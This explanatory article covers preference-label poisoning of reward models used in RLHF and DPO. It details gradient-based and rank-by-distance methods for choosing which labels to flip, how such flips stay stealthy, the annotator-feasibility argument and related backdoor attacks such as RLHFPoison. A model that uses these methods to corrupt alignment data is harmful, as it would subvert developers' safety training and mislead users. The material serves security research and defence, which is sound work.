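# Preference poisoning attacks on reward model learning

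## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what the attacker can change

A preference poisoning attack corrupts the human judgments from which a machine learning system learns what people want. Many systems learn this from comparisons. A person looks at two outcomes, such as two chatbot responses, robot trajectories or product reviews, and records which is better. Developers use these records, called preference labels, to train a reward model, a function that gives each outcome a numerical score. An attacker who reverses some of the labels can shift the scores and change the behavior of any system that relies on the reward model.

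*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much damage an attacker can do by reversing a small share of the labels. The six researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, posted the first version in February 2024. Their October revision added a test on a language model trained with the poisoned rewards and a discussion of whether anyone could carry out the attack. The paper then appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

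### From comparisons to rewards

The training data are $n$ comparisons, $D=\{(x_i,y_i,o_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$. In comparison $i$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are lists of numbers that describe the two outcomes. The preference label $o_i$ is 0 if the person preferred $x_i$, 1 if they preferred $y_i$, and 0.5 if they were indifferent.

People are inconsistent, so the learner needs an assumption about how underlying preferences produce labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every outcome has a true reward $R$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y$ to $x$ (written $y \succ x$) is

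$$\Pr\{y \succ x \mid R\} = \frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{R(x)}+e^{R(y)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y)-R(x))}}.$$

The right-hand form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If $y$ has a reward 2 points higher than $x$, people choose $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Equal rewards give even odds, and adding 100 to every reward does not change the probabilities.

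The learner does not know $R$. It fits a model $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters (the weights of a neural network, for example), by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(D;\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-o_i)\log \Pr\{x_i \succ y_i \mid R_\theta\}+o_i\log \Pr\{y_i \succ x_i \mid R_\theta\}\Big].$$

Only the first term counts when $o_i$ is 0, and only the second when it is 1. An indifferent answer gives each term half weight. Minimizing this sum finds the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which is why the method is called maximum-likelihood estimation.

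A label flip reverses $o_i$ and leaves both outcomes unchanged. In the pair above, the model scores the winner 2 points higher. The pair adds about 0.13 to the loss with the honest label and about 2.13 with the flipped one. The slopes matter more than these totals because training follows the slope of the loss. The honest label widens the gap with a slope of 0.12, since the model already ranks the pair correctly, while the flipped label narrows it with a slope of 0.88. At that point in training, one flipped label has more effect than seven honest labels on the same pair. This partly explains why a small share of flips can matter, although every other comparison involving similar outcomes still affects the same parameters.

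The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models helpful and harmless. They fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on preference labels, and then train the language model (the "policy") to produce responses that score well. The last step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, as Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, set out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but puts

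$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

in place of the reward. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $q$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the two together. Under DPO a flipped label acts on the policy directly, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works out attacks of that kind.

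People also use reward models outside language. In control problems, the models score trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a robot or game-playing agent goes through. In recommendation, they help decide which products to show a customer. Wu and colleagues attacked reward models in all of these settings.

### What the attacker may touch

The attacker in Wu and colleagues' threat model can flip at most $B$ labels. If $\delta_i$ is the change to label $i$, so that the poisoned label is $o_i+\delta_i$, the constraint is $\sum_i|\delta_i|\le B$. The attacker cannot change the outcomes themselves, because whoever runs the data collection normally fixes them before any annotator sees a pair.

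An attacker could get into this position by signing up as an annotator on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, getting hired through an outsourcing firm, bribing existing annotators, or infecting users' devices with malware that submits false answers. Each false label takes money or effort, which justifies the budget. A careless annotator's mistakes are scattered across the dataset and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker picks the labels that serve a purpose.

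Much of the research on data poisoning lets the attacker add data rather than flip labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected preference pairs in which the winning response mentioned a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone. A language model wrote these responses to resemble the genuine ones. With one dataset of 44,000 comparisons, the reward model originally scored a response with a favorable mention above the response people had preferred 30.5% of the time. Adding 2,000 of the injected pairs raised this to 95.2%. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot add mentions of Coca Cola, and has to rely on existing comparisons whose outcomes are close enough to the one the attacker cares about.

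In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger during training, and the model behaves normally until an input contains that trigger. *RLHFPoison* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a language model write longer answers to questions containing a trigger word. That attack also flips labels, so flipped labels alone can create a backdoor. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' work uses no trigger and wants the reward model to misjudge the target outcome every time.

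### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the architecture of the learner's model, such as the number and size of a neural network's layers. A black-box attacker does not, and has to plan the flips on a substitute network and hope that they also work on the learner's model. Neither attacker knows the random starting values of the training run, and different starting values can give a neural network different final parameters.

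The terms white-box and black-box also describe the attacker's access to the data. A white-box attacker sees all of $D$ and can flip any label in it, while a black-box attacker sees and can change only a subset. Wu and colleagues assumed in the first version of their paper that the attacker knew the data, and studied partial knowledge in the revision. The black-box case better describes a hired annotator, who sees only part of the data.

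### Promotion and demotion

In a promotion attack, the attacker wants a target outcome $c$ to score at least as high as other outcomes. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the distribution of outcomes that $c$ will compete with, and $\tilde{D}(\delta)$ the dataset after the flips $\delta$. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\{R_\theta(c)\ge R_\theta(x)\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(\tilde{D}(\delta);\theta'),\quad \sum_i|\delta_i|\le B.$$

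With several targets, the attacker maximizes the sum of these probabilities. The problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses the flips before the learner trains on the result in the ordinary way, and the effect of the flips can be measured only on the trained model. Trying every set of flips is impractical. The recommendation experiment has 4,500 training comparisons, and there are more than $10^{100}$ ways to choose 1% of them. Wu and colleagues therefore use two families of approximate attack, one that uses gradients and one that ranks comparisons by their distance from the target.

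In demotion, the attacker minimizes the same probability. A firm might want a competitor's product to rank low, or a malicious group might want a chatbot to stop offering vaccine information.

Nobody knows $\mathcal{P}$ exactly, so the attacker estimates the probability from a sample of $N$ outcomes, typically drawn from the dataset itself. Wu and colleagues prove that this substitution is sound if $N$ exceeds

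$$\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will tolerate, $\gamma$ the chance of exceeding it, and $d$ the dimension of the class of reward models. The bound grows only polynomially, but it is large. With $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$ it comes to about 700,000 outcomes, far more than the experiments use. The case that sampling works at realistic sizes therefore rests on the experiments.

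### Why the flips are hard to see

Preference labels cannot be checked against a correct answer. If an annotator prefers the blunter of two responses, a reviewer may find the choice odd but cannot tell from the label whether it reflects unusual taste or malice. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* measures stealth by test accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the outcome the person preferred. An attack counts as stealthy if accuracy hardly falls. The paper checks accuracy after the attack, and none of its attacks tries to protect it. The paper adds that a fall of more than 10% need not discredit the data, since developers could attribute it to ordinary disagreement between people.

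Test accuracy is reasonable to monitor because developers already compute it. But it averages over the whole test set, and an attack on one outcome may not affect most of those comparisons. It also doesn't account for who supplied each label. When several people judge the same pair, a developer could catch an attack that test accuracy misses by looking for an annotator who repeatedly disagrees with the others, or who disagrees only on one kind of response.

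### Seventy annotators

Wu and colleagues argue that the attack is feasible by pointing to an open safety dataset with about 330,000 question-answer pairs and only 70 annotators. They note that four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. This figure is 4/70, or 5.7%, and assumes that every annotator does an equal share of the work.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. Each pair received an average of 3.34 annotations from different people. The dataset also includes 361,903 comparisons of responses for harmlessness, the kind of label that a reward model learns from. If the annotators had shared these comparisons equally, four of them would have handled about 20,700.

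Annotators agreed on which response was less harmful only 60.91% of the time, which makes an attacker harder to detect. If this figure is the chance that two honest annotators agree on a pair, someone who reversed every label would agree with the others only 39% of the time and would soon be noticed. But Wu and colleagues report complete success with as few as 0.3% of the labels flipped. Four annotators out of 70 could flip that many by reversing about one in twenty of their own labels, which would lower their agreement with the others from 61% to 60%.

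That calculation assumes that the annotators receive the useful comparisons. In BeaverTails, a contractor, AIJet Data, assigned the workloads, so annotators had little control over which comparisons they received. An annotator could choose which of the assigned labels to flip, but four people with 5.7% of the work would on average see only 5.7% of the comparisons close to any given target. Majority voting over repeated labels would weaken their influence further.

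Other controls would also have hindered an attacker. Ji and colleagues hired the 70 annotators from a pool of roughly 200 after a test that required 90% agreement with the research team's answers. The contractor's staff reviewed every annotated pair, and the researchers then sampled at least 10% of each inspected batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it. Agreement on honest batches was 88% to 92%, so an annotator who flipped one label in twenty would have risked rejection. The rules also required every response marked safe to rank above every response marked unsafe, so an attacker who wanted to rank a harmful response above a harmless one would have had to get the safety marking changed too.

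So the 6% figure is better read as the share of labels that four annotators could change than as a share they could pick freely from the whole dataset. The white-box threat model assumes that the attacker can pick freely, which fits either an employee of the contractor who assigns the pairs or handles the finished files, or a person who republishes an altered copy of a public dataset. The second route deserves some attention because developers commonly run RLHF on public preference data to avoid the cost of collecting their own, as Baumgärtner and colleagues observe.

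## How the attacks choose which labels to flip

An attacker who can flip any label in the dataset still has to find the ones that are useful to flip, and Wu and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The gradient-based attack estimates how much each label affects the trained reward model, then flips the labels where a change would help the attacker most. The rank-by-distance attack skips that calculation and flips the labels on comparisons that involve outcomes similar to the target.

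### The gradient-based attack

The number of outcomes that the target matches or beats is awkward to optimize because it moves in jumps. If the target scores 1.0 and a rival scores 1.5, raising the target to 1.4 gains nothing, and raising it to 1.5 suddenly adds a win. Gradient methods need a quantity that responds to small changes. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the count with the gap between the target's reward and the average reward in a sample of $N$ outcomes:

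$$U(\delta)=R_\theta(c)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_\theta(x_j).$$

With several targets, the attacker adds up their gaps. A demotion attack uses the same expression and makes it as small as possible.

A larger average gap $U$ doesn't always mean a higher rank for the target. Suppose one set of flips leaves the target with a score of 1 and three other outcomes with scores of 2, 2 and −10. The three average −2, so the gap is 3, but the target outscores only one of them. If a different set of flips left the target at 1 and the other three at 0.5, the gap would be 0.5 and the target would outscore all three. An attacker who maximizes $U$ would choose the first set, even though the second ranks the target higher. $U$ also doubles if training doubles every reward, which doesn't change the ranking.

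The labels are a further obstacle, since each one either flips or does not. The attack gets around this by letting labels vary continuously while it searches. A label of 0.3 gives 70% of the weight in the loss to $x_i$ winning and 30% to $y_i$ winning. It then makes sense to ask how $U$ responds to a slight change in label $i$:

$$\frac{dU}{d\delta_i}=\Big(\nabla_\theta R_\theta(c)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x_j)\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{d\theta}{d\delta_i}.$$

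The part in parentheses is how the gap depends on the model's parameters, which standard machine learning software computes easily. The last factor, the effect of one label on the trained parameters, is harder to compute because there is no formula for those parameters, which come from a training run.

The implicit function theorem supplies the derivative anyway. When training finishes, the slope of the loss is zero. A nudge to one label makes the slope at the old parameters slightly different from zero, and the parameters have to move until it is zero again. To a first approximation they move by

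$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta_i}=-H^{-1}g_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the change in slope per unit of change in label $i$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. If the loss curves sharply, a small movement brings the slope back to zero.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Create several networks with different random starting weights, since the attacker does not know which ones the learner will use.
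2. For each network, compute the derivative of $U$ with respect to every label, normalize it, and move the labels a step in that direction.
3. Clip the changes so that every label stays between 0 and 1.
4. Average the changes over the networks.
5. Flip the $B$ labels with the largest average change.

With clipping, a label of 0 can only go up and a label of 1 can only go down, so a label that already suits the attacker gets a change of zero. Without clipping, the attack could flip a label because the flip has a large effect, even if that effect hurts the attacker.

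Wu and colleagues point out that this method is a heuristic. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to a label, but the attacker flips each chosen label completely. The formula for $d\theta/d\delta$ also assumes that the network has finished training, whereas their algorithm, as written, applies it to networks with random weights. They treat training the networks first as a separate variant.

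### When the Hessian is too big

A network with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and the attack needs its inverse. For 10,000 parameters that is 100 million entries, which is manageable. LLaMA-7B, the language model in Wu and colleagues' safety experiment, has about 7 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. They used only rank-by-distance attacks in that experiment. For models of intermediate size, they tried three workarounds.

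The conjugate gradient method treats the calculation as a system of linear equations and improves a guess at the solution step by step. It needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute without storing the full matrix. In practice, the method either ran very slowly or produced weak attacks.

The attacker can also shrink the problem with a learned embedding. The attacker trains a reward model on clean data and takes the short list of numbers the model computes internally for each outcome. A small network that uses those numbers as input has a small Hessian. But the calculation treats the embedding as fixed, while training on the poisoned labels would change it.

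The attacker can also compress the original descriptions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the outcomes vary most. Wu and colleagues used PCA to reduce each game image and product review to 20 numbers. PCA needs no trained reward model. The attacker plans the flips on a small network that takes the compressed inputs, so the attack is already black-box with respect to the reward model's architecture.

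### The rank-by-distance attack

To promote a target outcome, the attacker measures the distance between the target and the losing outcome in each comparison, then flips the labels of the $B$ comparisons with the smallest distances. Outcomes similar to the target now win those comparisons, and because a reward model tends to give similar outcomes similar scores, the target's score should rise too. To demote a target, the attacker measures the distance to the winning outcome instead, so the flips turn wins for similar outcomes into losses. With several targets, the attacker uses the distance to the nearest one.

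Wu and colleagues define distance in three ways:

- RBD-Norm uses the ordinary Euclidean distance between the lists of numbers that describe the two outcomes.
- RBD-Reward uses the difference between their scores under a reward model trained on clean data.
- RBD-Embedding uses the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in that clean model. It is meant for inputs such as images, where a pixel-by-pixel comparison may say little about similarity.

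RBD-Norm needs the least information because it uses no reward model and no knowledge of how the learner will train one. An annotator could apply a rough version by eye, reversing the answer whenever the worse response looks like the one to promote. The other two variants need enough clean data to train a model first.

A weakness of RBD-Reward is that two outcomes can get the same score for unrelated reasons. A rude answer and an incoherent one might both score −3, but flipping a label so that the rude one wins may not help promote the incoherent one. In Wu and colleagues' promotion experiments, the target is the outcome with the lowest clean reward, so RBD-Reward in effect flips the comparisons with the lowest-scoring losers, whether or not those losers resemble the target.

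All three variants ignore the other outcome in the pair. They also ignore how the flips combine.

### An example with four comparisons

In this example, the reward model has one parameter, $R_\theta(x)=\theta x$, and each outcome $x$ is a single number. The attacker wants to promote the outcome $x=0$ and can flip two of the four labels. The last column shows the estimated effect of each flip, calculated with the implicit function formula starting from the model trained on honest labels.

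| Comparison | Winner | Loser | Loser's distance from target | Winner minus loser | Estimated change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.12 |
| P2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | −0.43 |
| P3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | −4 | +0.25 |
| P4 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.40 |

Training on honest labels gives $\theta\approx0.25$. The target always scores 0 and every other outcome scores above 0, so the target ranks last. The attacker needs to make $\theta$ negative.

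Rank-by-distance flips P4 and P1, whose losers are closest to 0, and retraining gives $\theta\approx-0.10$. The gradient-based attack flips P2 and P4, which have the largest estimated effects in the right direction, and retraining gives $\theta\approx-0.42$. Both attacks put the target first, with a success rate of 100%, but the average gap $U$ is about 0.4 for rank-by-distance and 1.6 for the gradient-based attack.

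The estimates are approximate. Adding those for P2 and P4 to the honest value predicts $\theta\approx-0.58$, well below the true result. Clipping keeps the attacker from flipping P3, which would push $\theta$ back up. P3 has a larger estimated effect than P1, so an attacker with three flips who ranked labels only by the size of their estimated effects would flip P3.

Rank-by-distance fails if P4 becomes a comparison between 0.6 and 0.5. Its loser is still the closest to the target, so the attack still flips P4 and P1. But flipping the preference between two nearly identical outcomes hardly affects the model, so $\theta$ stays positive and the target remains last. The gradient-based attack would flip P2 and P1 and succeed.

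The two methods can agree on demotion. In the original example, the winners closest to $x=9$ are 9 and 7, so rank-by-distance flips P2 and P4 to demote it. The gradient-based attack flips the same pairs.

### What the sampling theorem proves

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 4.3, which gives the sample-size bound in the previous section, covers only the step of counting wins against a sample. It shows that if the sample is large enough, an attacker who found the best flips for that sample would very probably come within a small error of the best achievable success rate. Their theory doesn't show how close either attack comes to the best possible set of flips.

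To prove this, Wu and colleagues reduce the two levels of the problem to one. Each set of flips leads to some set of trained parameters, so the attacker is in effect choosing among the parameters that flips can produce. These are a subset of all the parameters the model could have, so standard results about learning from samples apply.

The theorem applies to an attacker who has found the best flips, but it provides no way to find them. It is also about the number of wins, whereas the gradient-based attack maximizes the average gap. The proof assumes that the possible reward models form a vector space, so that adding two of them gives another possible reward model. That holds for linear models but generally not for neural networks of a fixed size, which most of the experiments use.

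### Treating each flip as a fixed shift

Later work says more about the flips themselves, at the price of a simpler model. In May 2026 Chenye Yang, Weiyu Xu and Lifeng Lai published *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, which analyzes DPO with a log-linear policy. Such a policy describes each response $y$ to a prompt $q$ by a fixed list of features $\psi(q,y)$, and gives the response a probability proportional to $e^{\psi(q,y)^\top\theta}$. The central result is that flipping comparison $i$ always adds the same vector to the gradient of the loss,

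$$v_i=\beta\,\big(\psi(q_i,y_i^{\text{win}})-\psi(q_i,y_i^{\text{lose}})\big),$$

whatever the current value of $\theta$.

The pair with the 2-point reward gap in the previous section shows why. Its two slopes, 0.12 with the honest label and 0.88 with the flipped one, act in opposite directions, so the flip makes a total change of 1. The slopes depend on the gap but always add up to 1. The same holds for a linear reward model, without the factor $\beta$, so the "winner minus loser" column in the table lists the shifts for the four-comparison example.

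With fixed shifts, that example has an exact solution. At $\theta=0$, the slope of the honest loss is −5.75, and the attacker has to make it positive for the trained $\theta$ to be negative. Flipping P2 adds 7 to the slope and flipping P4 adds 6.5, so either flip alone is enough, and both attacks used one more flip than they needed. An annotator who could change only P1 and P3 could add at most 2, so could not succeed.

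In general, the attacker picks a target policy with parameters $\theta^\dagger$ and computes the honest gradient there, $g^\dagger$. Training on the poisoned data will end at $\theta^\dagger$ if the flips cancel that gradient:

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{F}}v_i=-g^\dagger,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of flipped comparisons. Only the total matters, so two sets of flips with the same total produce the same model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, had already used this to make existing attacks cheaper. For a linear reward on fixed embeddings, they turn any set of flips into one that reaches the same reward at equal or lower cost, although their proof allows fractional changes to labels.

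Finding the smallest suitable set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Yang, Xu and Lai therefore propose a greedy attack, Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A). It starts with the gradient the flips must cancel. At each step, it picks the unused comparison whose shift lines up best with what remains of that gradient and subtracts that shift. It stops when the remainder is small or the budget runs out. They also propose a slower attack, based on lattice algorithms, that aims for the fewest flips.

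The greedy attack provably picks the right comparisons when their shifts point in sufficiently different directions. The coherence $\mu$ measures this as the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. If all shifts have the same length, the guarantee for $K$ flips requires $\mu<1/(2K-1)$, or about 0.053 for ten flips. Real preference data are unlikely to satisfy this. In a random subset of the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset, $\mu$ was 0.807, and in a subset chosen for low coherence it was still 0.263. But the condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because when two comparisons have almost the same shift, picking the wrong one works almost as well.

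### When no attack can work

Fixed shifts also make it possible to rule attacks out. Let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining gradient that the attacker will tolerate, $v_{\max}$ the length of the longest shift, and $\lVert V\rVert_2$ the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the shifts. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, no set of $K$ or fewer flips can succeed if either of these holds:

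$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2-\varepsilon>\sqrt{K}\,\lVert V\rVert_2,$$

$$\big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2-\varepsilon\big)^2>v_{\max}^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The second condition depends on how far the flips can shift the gradient together. Ten shifts of length 1 reach a distance of 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are at right angles to one another. The limit is 5.8 for the low-coherence subset ($\mu = 0.263$) and 9.1 for the random subset ($\mu = 0.807$). If the gradient to cancel is longer than the limit, no choice of ten flips can cancel it. A dataset that fails both tests may or may not be open to attack.

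These tests give limited reassurance about promotion attacks because they only rule out steering training to one particular policy. An attacker promoting an outcome would accept any model that ranks it high, which in the four-comparison example means any model with negative $\theta$. A developer would have to rule out every such model, and would need the honest gradient $g^\dagger$, which can't be obtained from data that someone may already have poisoned.

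The experiments were small. In each trial, the researchers chose some comparisons at random, added up their shifts and made the total the attacker's goal, so a successful attack always existed. On Stanford Human Preferences, the greedy attack looked for 10 planted flips among 401 comparisons. In a separate trial with 7 planted flips among 50 comparisons, both algorithms found all seven, the greedy one in about 0.0001 seconds and the lattice one in 0.7 seconds. The trials test whether the algorithms can recover a known answer, but not how often an attacker with a goal of their own would find suitable flips in the data.

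In the trial with 50 comparisons, retraining on the flipped labels moved the policy about 0.224 from the clean one. The policies in these experiments ended about 0.012 from the intended one. The 0.012 distance is weak evidence that the attack was precise, because it changed little even when the lattice attack missed many of the planted flips. With so few comparisons, different flips can produce similar policies.

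In their October follow-up, Yang and colleagues ran the greedy attack at a much larger scale, flipping the labels on 48,000 of 160,000 training pairs. They describe the 30% share as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers do. The policy was again log-linear, on top of fixed text embeddings. For a neural policy that learns its own features, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount changes during training. An attacker can compute the shifts at the target policy and choose flips that cancel the gradient there, but training may settle on a different policy.

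## How often the attacks succeed, and why the number of flips needed varies

Wu and colleagues tried the attacks on language-model safety, simulated robots, Atari games and product reviews, mostly letting the attacker flip 1% to 10% of the labels. The attacker's task was hard, because promotion attacks had to raise the outcome that the clean reward model ranked last, and demotion attacks had to lower the one it ranked first. Most results are averages over five runs, each with newly collected data, but the language-model experiment needed so much computation that they ran it only once.

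The success rate here measures the target's position in a ranking, not the share of attempts that worked. A promotion target starts at about 0%, since almost every other outcome outscores it, and reaches 100% when nothing does. At 50% it is in the middle of the ranking, which a seller who needs a product on the first page of results would count as a failure.

### Results in four domains

For the safety experiment, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions and then trained it as a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public dataset in which people judged which of two answers was less harmful. In the other domains, they based preferences on scores or ratings instead of having people compare outcomes by hand. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they used the simulator's own score to choose between 30-step trajectories of robots moving at random. They did the same with screen images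 from Atari. For Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, they compared the star ratings and used the language model BERT to turn each review into a list of numbers.

| Domain | Reward model | Best promotion result | Stronger family of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | LLaMA-7B | 100% at 0.3% | Rank-by-distance (the only one tried) |
| MuJoCo: Hopper | Small neural network | Over 60% at 5%, about 90% at 10% | Gradient-based |
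| MuJoCo: Reacher, Walker2D | Small neural network | Just over 50% at 10% | Gradient-based |
| Atari: Pong, Breakout, Qbert | Neural network for images | Nearly 50% at 5% | Little difference |
| Amazon reviews | Neural network | 60–70% at 1%, 100% at 5% | Rank-by-distance |
| Amazon reviews | Linear | 100% at 10% | Gradient-based, slightly |

The budgets are small in absolute numbers. The safety attack flipped about 90 labels, and 5% of the review data is 225 labels. Demotion also succeeded 100% of the time with 0.3% of labels flipped in the safety data and 5% in the reviews, and it was somewhat easier than promotion in MuJoCo. In Hopper, rank-by-distance demoted the best trajectory almost to the bottom with a 1% budget, which is at most a dozen flips.

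In MuJoCo, the gradient-based attack outperformed the other family of attacks mainly at larger budgets, and the two performed similarly at budgets up to 5%. The gradient-based attack did worse on images and reviews, probably partly because of the PCA compression.

The best distance measure also varied by task. Plain Euclidean distance was the best of the three in Qbert and the worst in Breakout. The headline figures use whichever variant did best in each setting. An attacker with the whole dataset could test the variants on a substitute model, but an annotator would have to guess which one to use and should expect a lower success rate.

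The variant that trains the attacker's networks first had almost no success in MuJoCo, but it was the best gradient method against the linear review model. Wu and colleagues attribute the MuJoCo failure to the attacker not knowing the learner's starting weights. Those weights hardly matter for a linear model, because its loss has a single lowest point that training reaches from any start.

The attack needed twice as many flips to reach 100% success against the linear model as against the neural network, although the two models were almost equally accurate on clean test data (91.5% and 92.3%). This is probably because the neural network fitted all of its training comparisons, while the linear model fitted 92.3% of them. A model that can fit every label can fit the flipped labels about the target as well as the unflipped ones, whereas a linear model has to fit some at the expense of others.

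Test accuracy fell only slightly in every domain, especially at budgets up to 5%. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the attacks.

### What the attacker can do without

In MuJoCo, the attacks worked about as well when the attacker did not know the reward model's architecture as when they did. But the attacker's substitute network was similar to the real one, since both had three layers, with 16 units in the middle layer of one and 32 in the other. The result is weaker evidence about attackers whose guess is far off.

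Success also fell fairly slowly as the attacker saw less of the data. Wu and colleagues tested this on the robots and games, but not on the safety data, where the attack may depend more on access to particular comparisons.

Rank-by-distance attacks run much faster than gradient-based ones. With the conjugate gradient method, a single gradient-based attack took about 12 hours in Atari and about 5 hours on the reviews.

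### Why 0.3% was enough for the language model

Wu and colleagues attribute the 0.3% figure to how people build safety datasets. The comparisons draw on a limited set of prompts and responses, so the same response appears in many pairs. The attacker can flip the pairs that contain the target or something very similar.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels and the target appears in ten of the comparisons, always against the same rival. It wins two. If every outcome has its own score, maximum-likelihood training chooses the reward gap at which the predicted chance of winning equals the observed share, so the gap is

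$$\ln\frac{2}{8}\approx-1.39.$$

Flipping four of the eight losses gives the target six wins and four losses, and the gap becomes

$$\ln\frac{6}{4}\approx+0.41.$$

By flipping four labels, or 0.4% of the total, the attacker has made the target outrank its rival. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, four flips would be 0.004%.

Beating one rival may not raise the target's rank much. If the rival ranks in the middle, a gap of 0.41 leaves the target only a little above the middle. But if the attacker flips all eight comparisons that the target lost, the target is undefeated and its score will keep rising for as long as training runs, which could put it above everything else.

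The share of labels flipped is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Difficulty depends more on how many honest comparisons lower the target's score, and whether the attacker can change their labels. In BeaverTails, an average answer appears in about seven comparisons. If the smaller dataset is similar, 90 flips would be enough to reverse every comparison the target loses, with most left over for comparisons involving similar responses. An annotator assigned a random 6% of the comparisons would on average see fewer than one of the ten in the example.

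Random robot trajectories hardly ever repeat, so an attacker in MuJoCo has to flip labels on trajectories similar to the target and rely on the network to generalize to the target. These flips also raise the scores of the similar trajectories, which the target must outscore. This may partly explain why Reacher and Walker2D stayed near 50%.

Flipping a label has a larger effect than adding a comparison, because it removes a loss as well as adding a win. In the ten-comparison example, four flips produce a gap of 0.41. An attacker who could only add comparisons would need ten new wins to produce the same gap.

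Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyze attackers who add pairs. They assume that the attacker can write two responses whose features differ in any way the attack requires. For a linear reward model in a chatbot-like setting, they prove that the attacker never needs more than

$$\left\lceil\frac{1}{\xi_{\max}}\Big(\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert\Big)\right\rceil$$

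added comparisons to produce a chosen policy. Here $\bar n$ is the number of honest comparisons, $\omega^\dagger$ a set of reward parameters that leads to the chosen policy, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large parameters, and $\xi_{\max}$ a constant of about 0.28. With 1,000 honest comparisons, $\lambda=1$ and $\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert=1$, the limit is about 7,200.

The formula above is only an upper limit, so a real attack may need far fewer pairs, though Yang and colleagues cite this work as proof that injection may need a large poisoned set. Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded by adding far fewer pairs than the honest dataset contained, although they had a different goal. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum, which grows with the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the reference policy. They subtract $\bar n$ from it, so it doesn't rule out an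 attack of any size when the honest dataset is large. They leave label flipping to future work.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Wu and colleagues ran the full RLHF process on the safety data to find out whether a poisoned reward model changes what a chatbot writes. They picked a target response at random. Without an attack, the chatbot gave this response to the corresponding prompt less than 1% of the time. It did so 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%.

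This is strong evidence that the damage carries over to the policy. It doesn't show that 0.3% of the labels would be enough, because the smallest budget tested was 1% and a random target is probably easier to promote than the lowest-ranked one.

The reward-model test may also require the target to outscore responses that don't matter to a chatbot attacker. It compares the target with a sample of responses, and most responses in a sample from the whole dataset would answer other questions. A policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it has received. Kusaka and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. A target could therefore outscore thousands of answers to other questions with no effect on the chatbot.

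RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison*, has a broader goal. It makes a chatbot's answers longer, which raises costs for anyone who pays by the token. It chooses the flips in three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which the shorter response won.
2. Keep those where a clean reward model scores the two responses most nearly equal, so that the flips do little harm to safety training.
3. Flip the ones with the largest difference in length.

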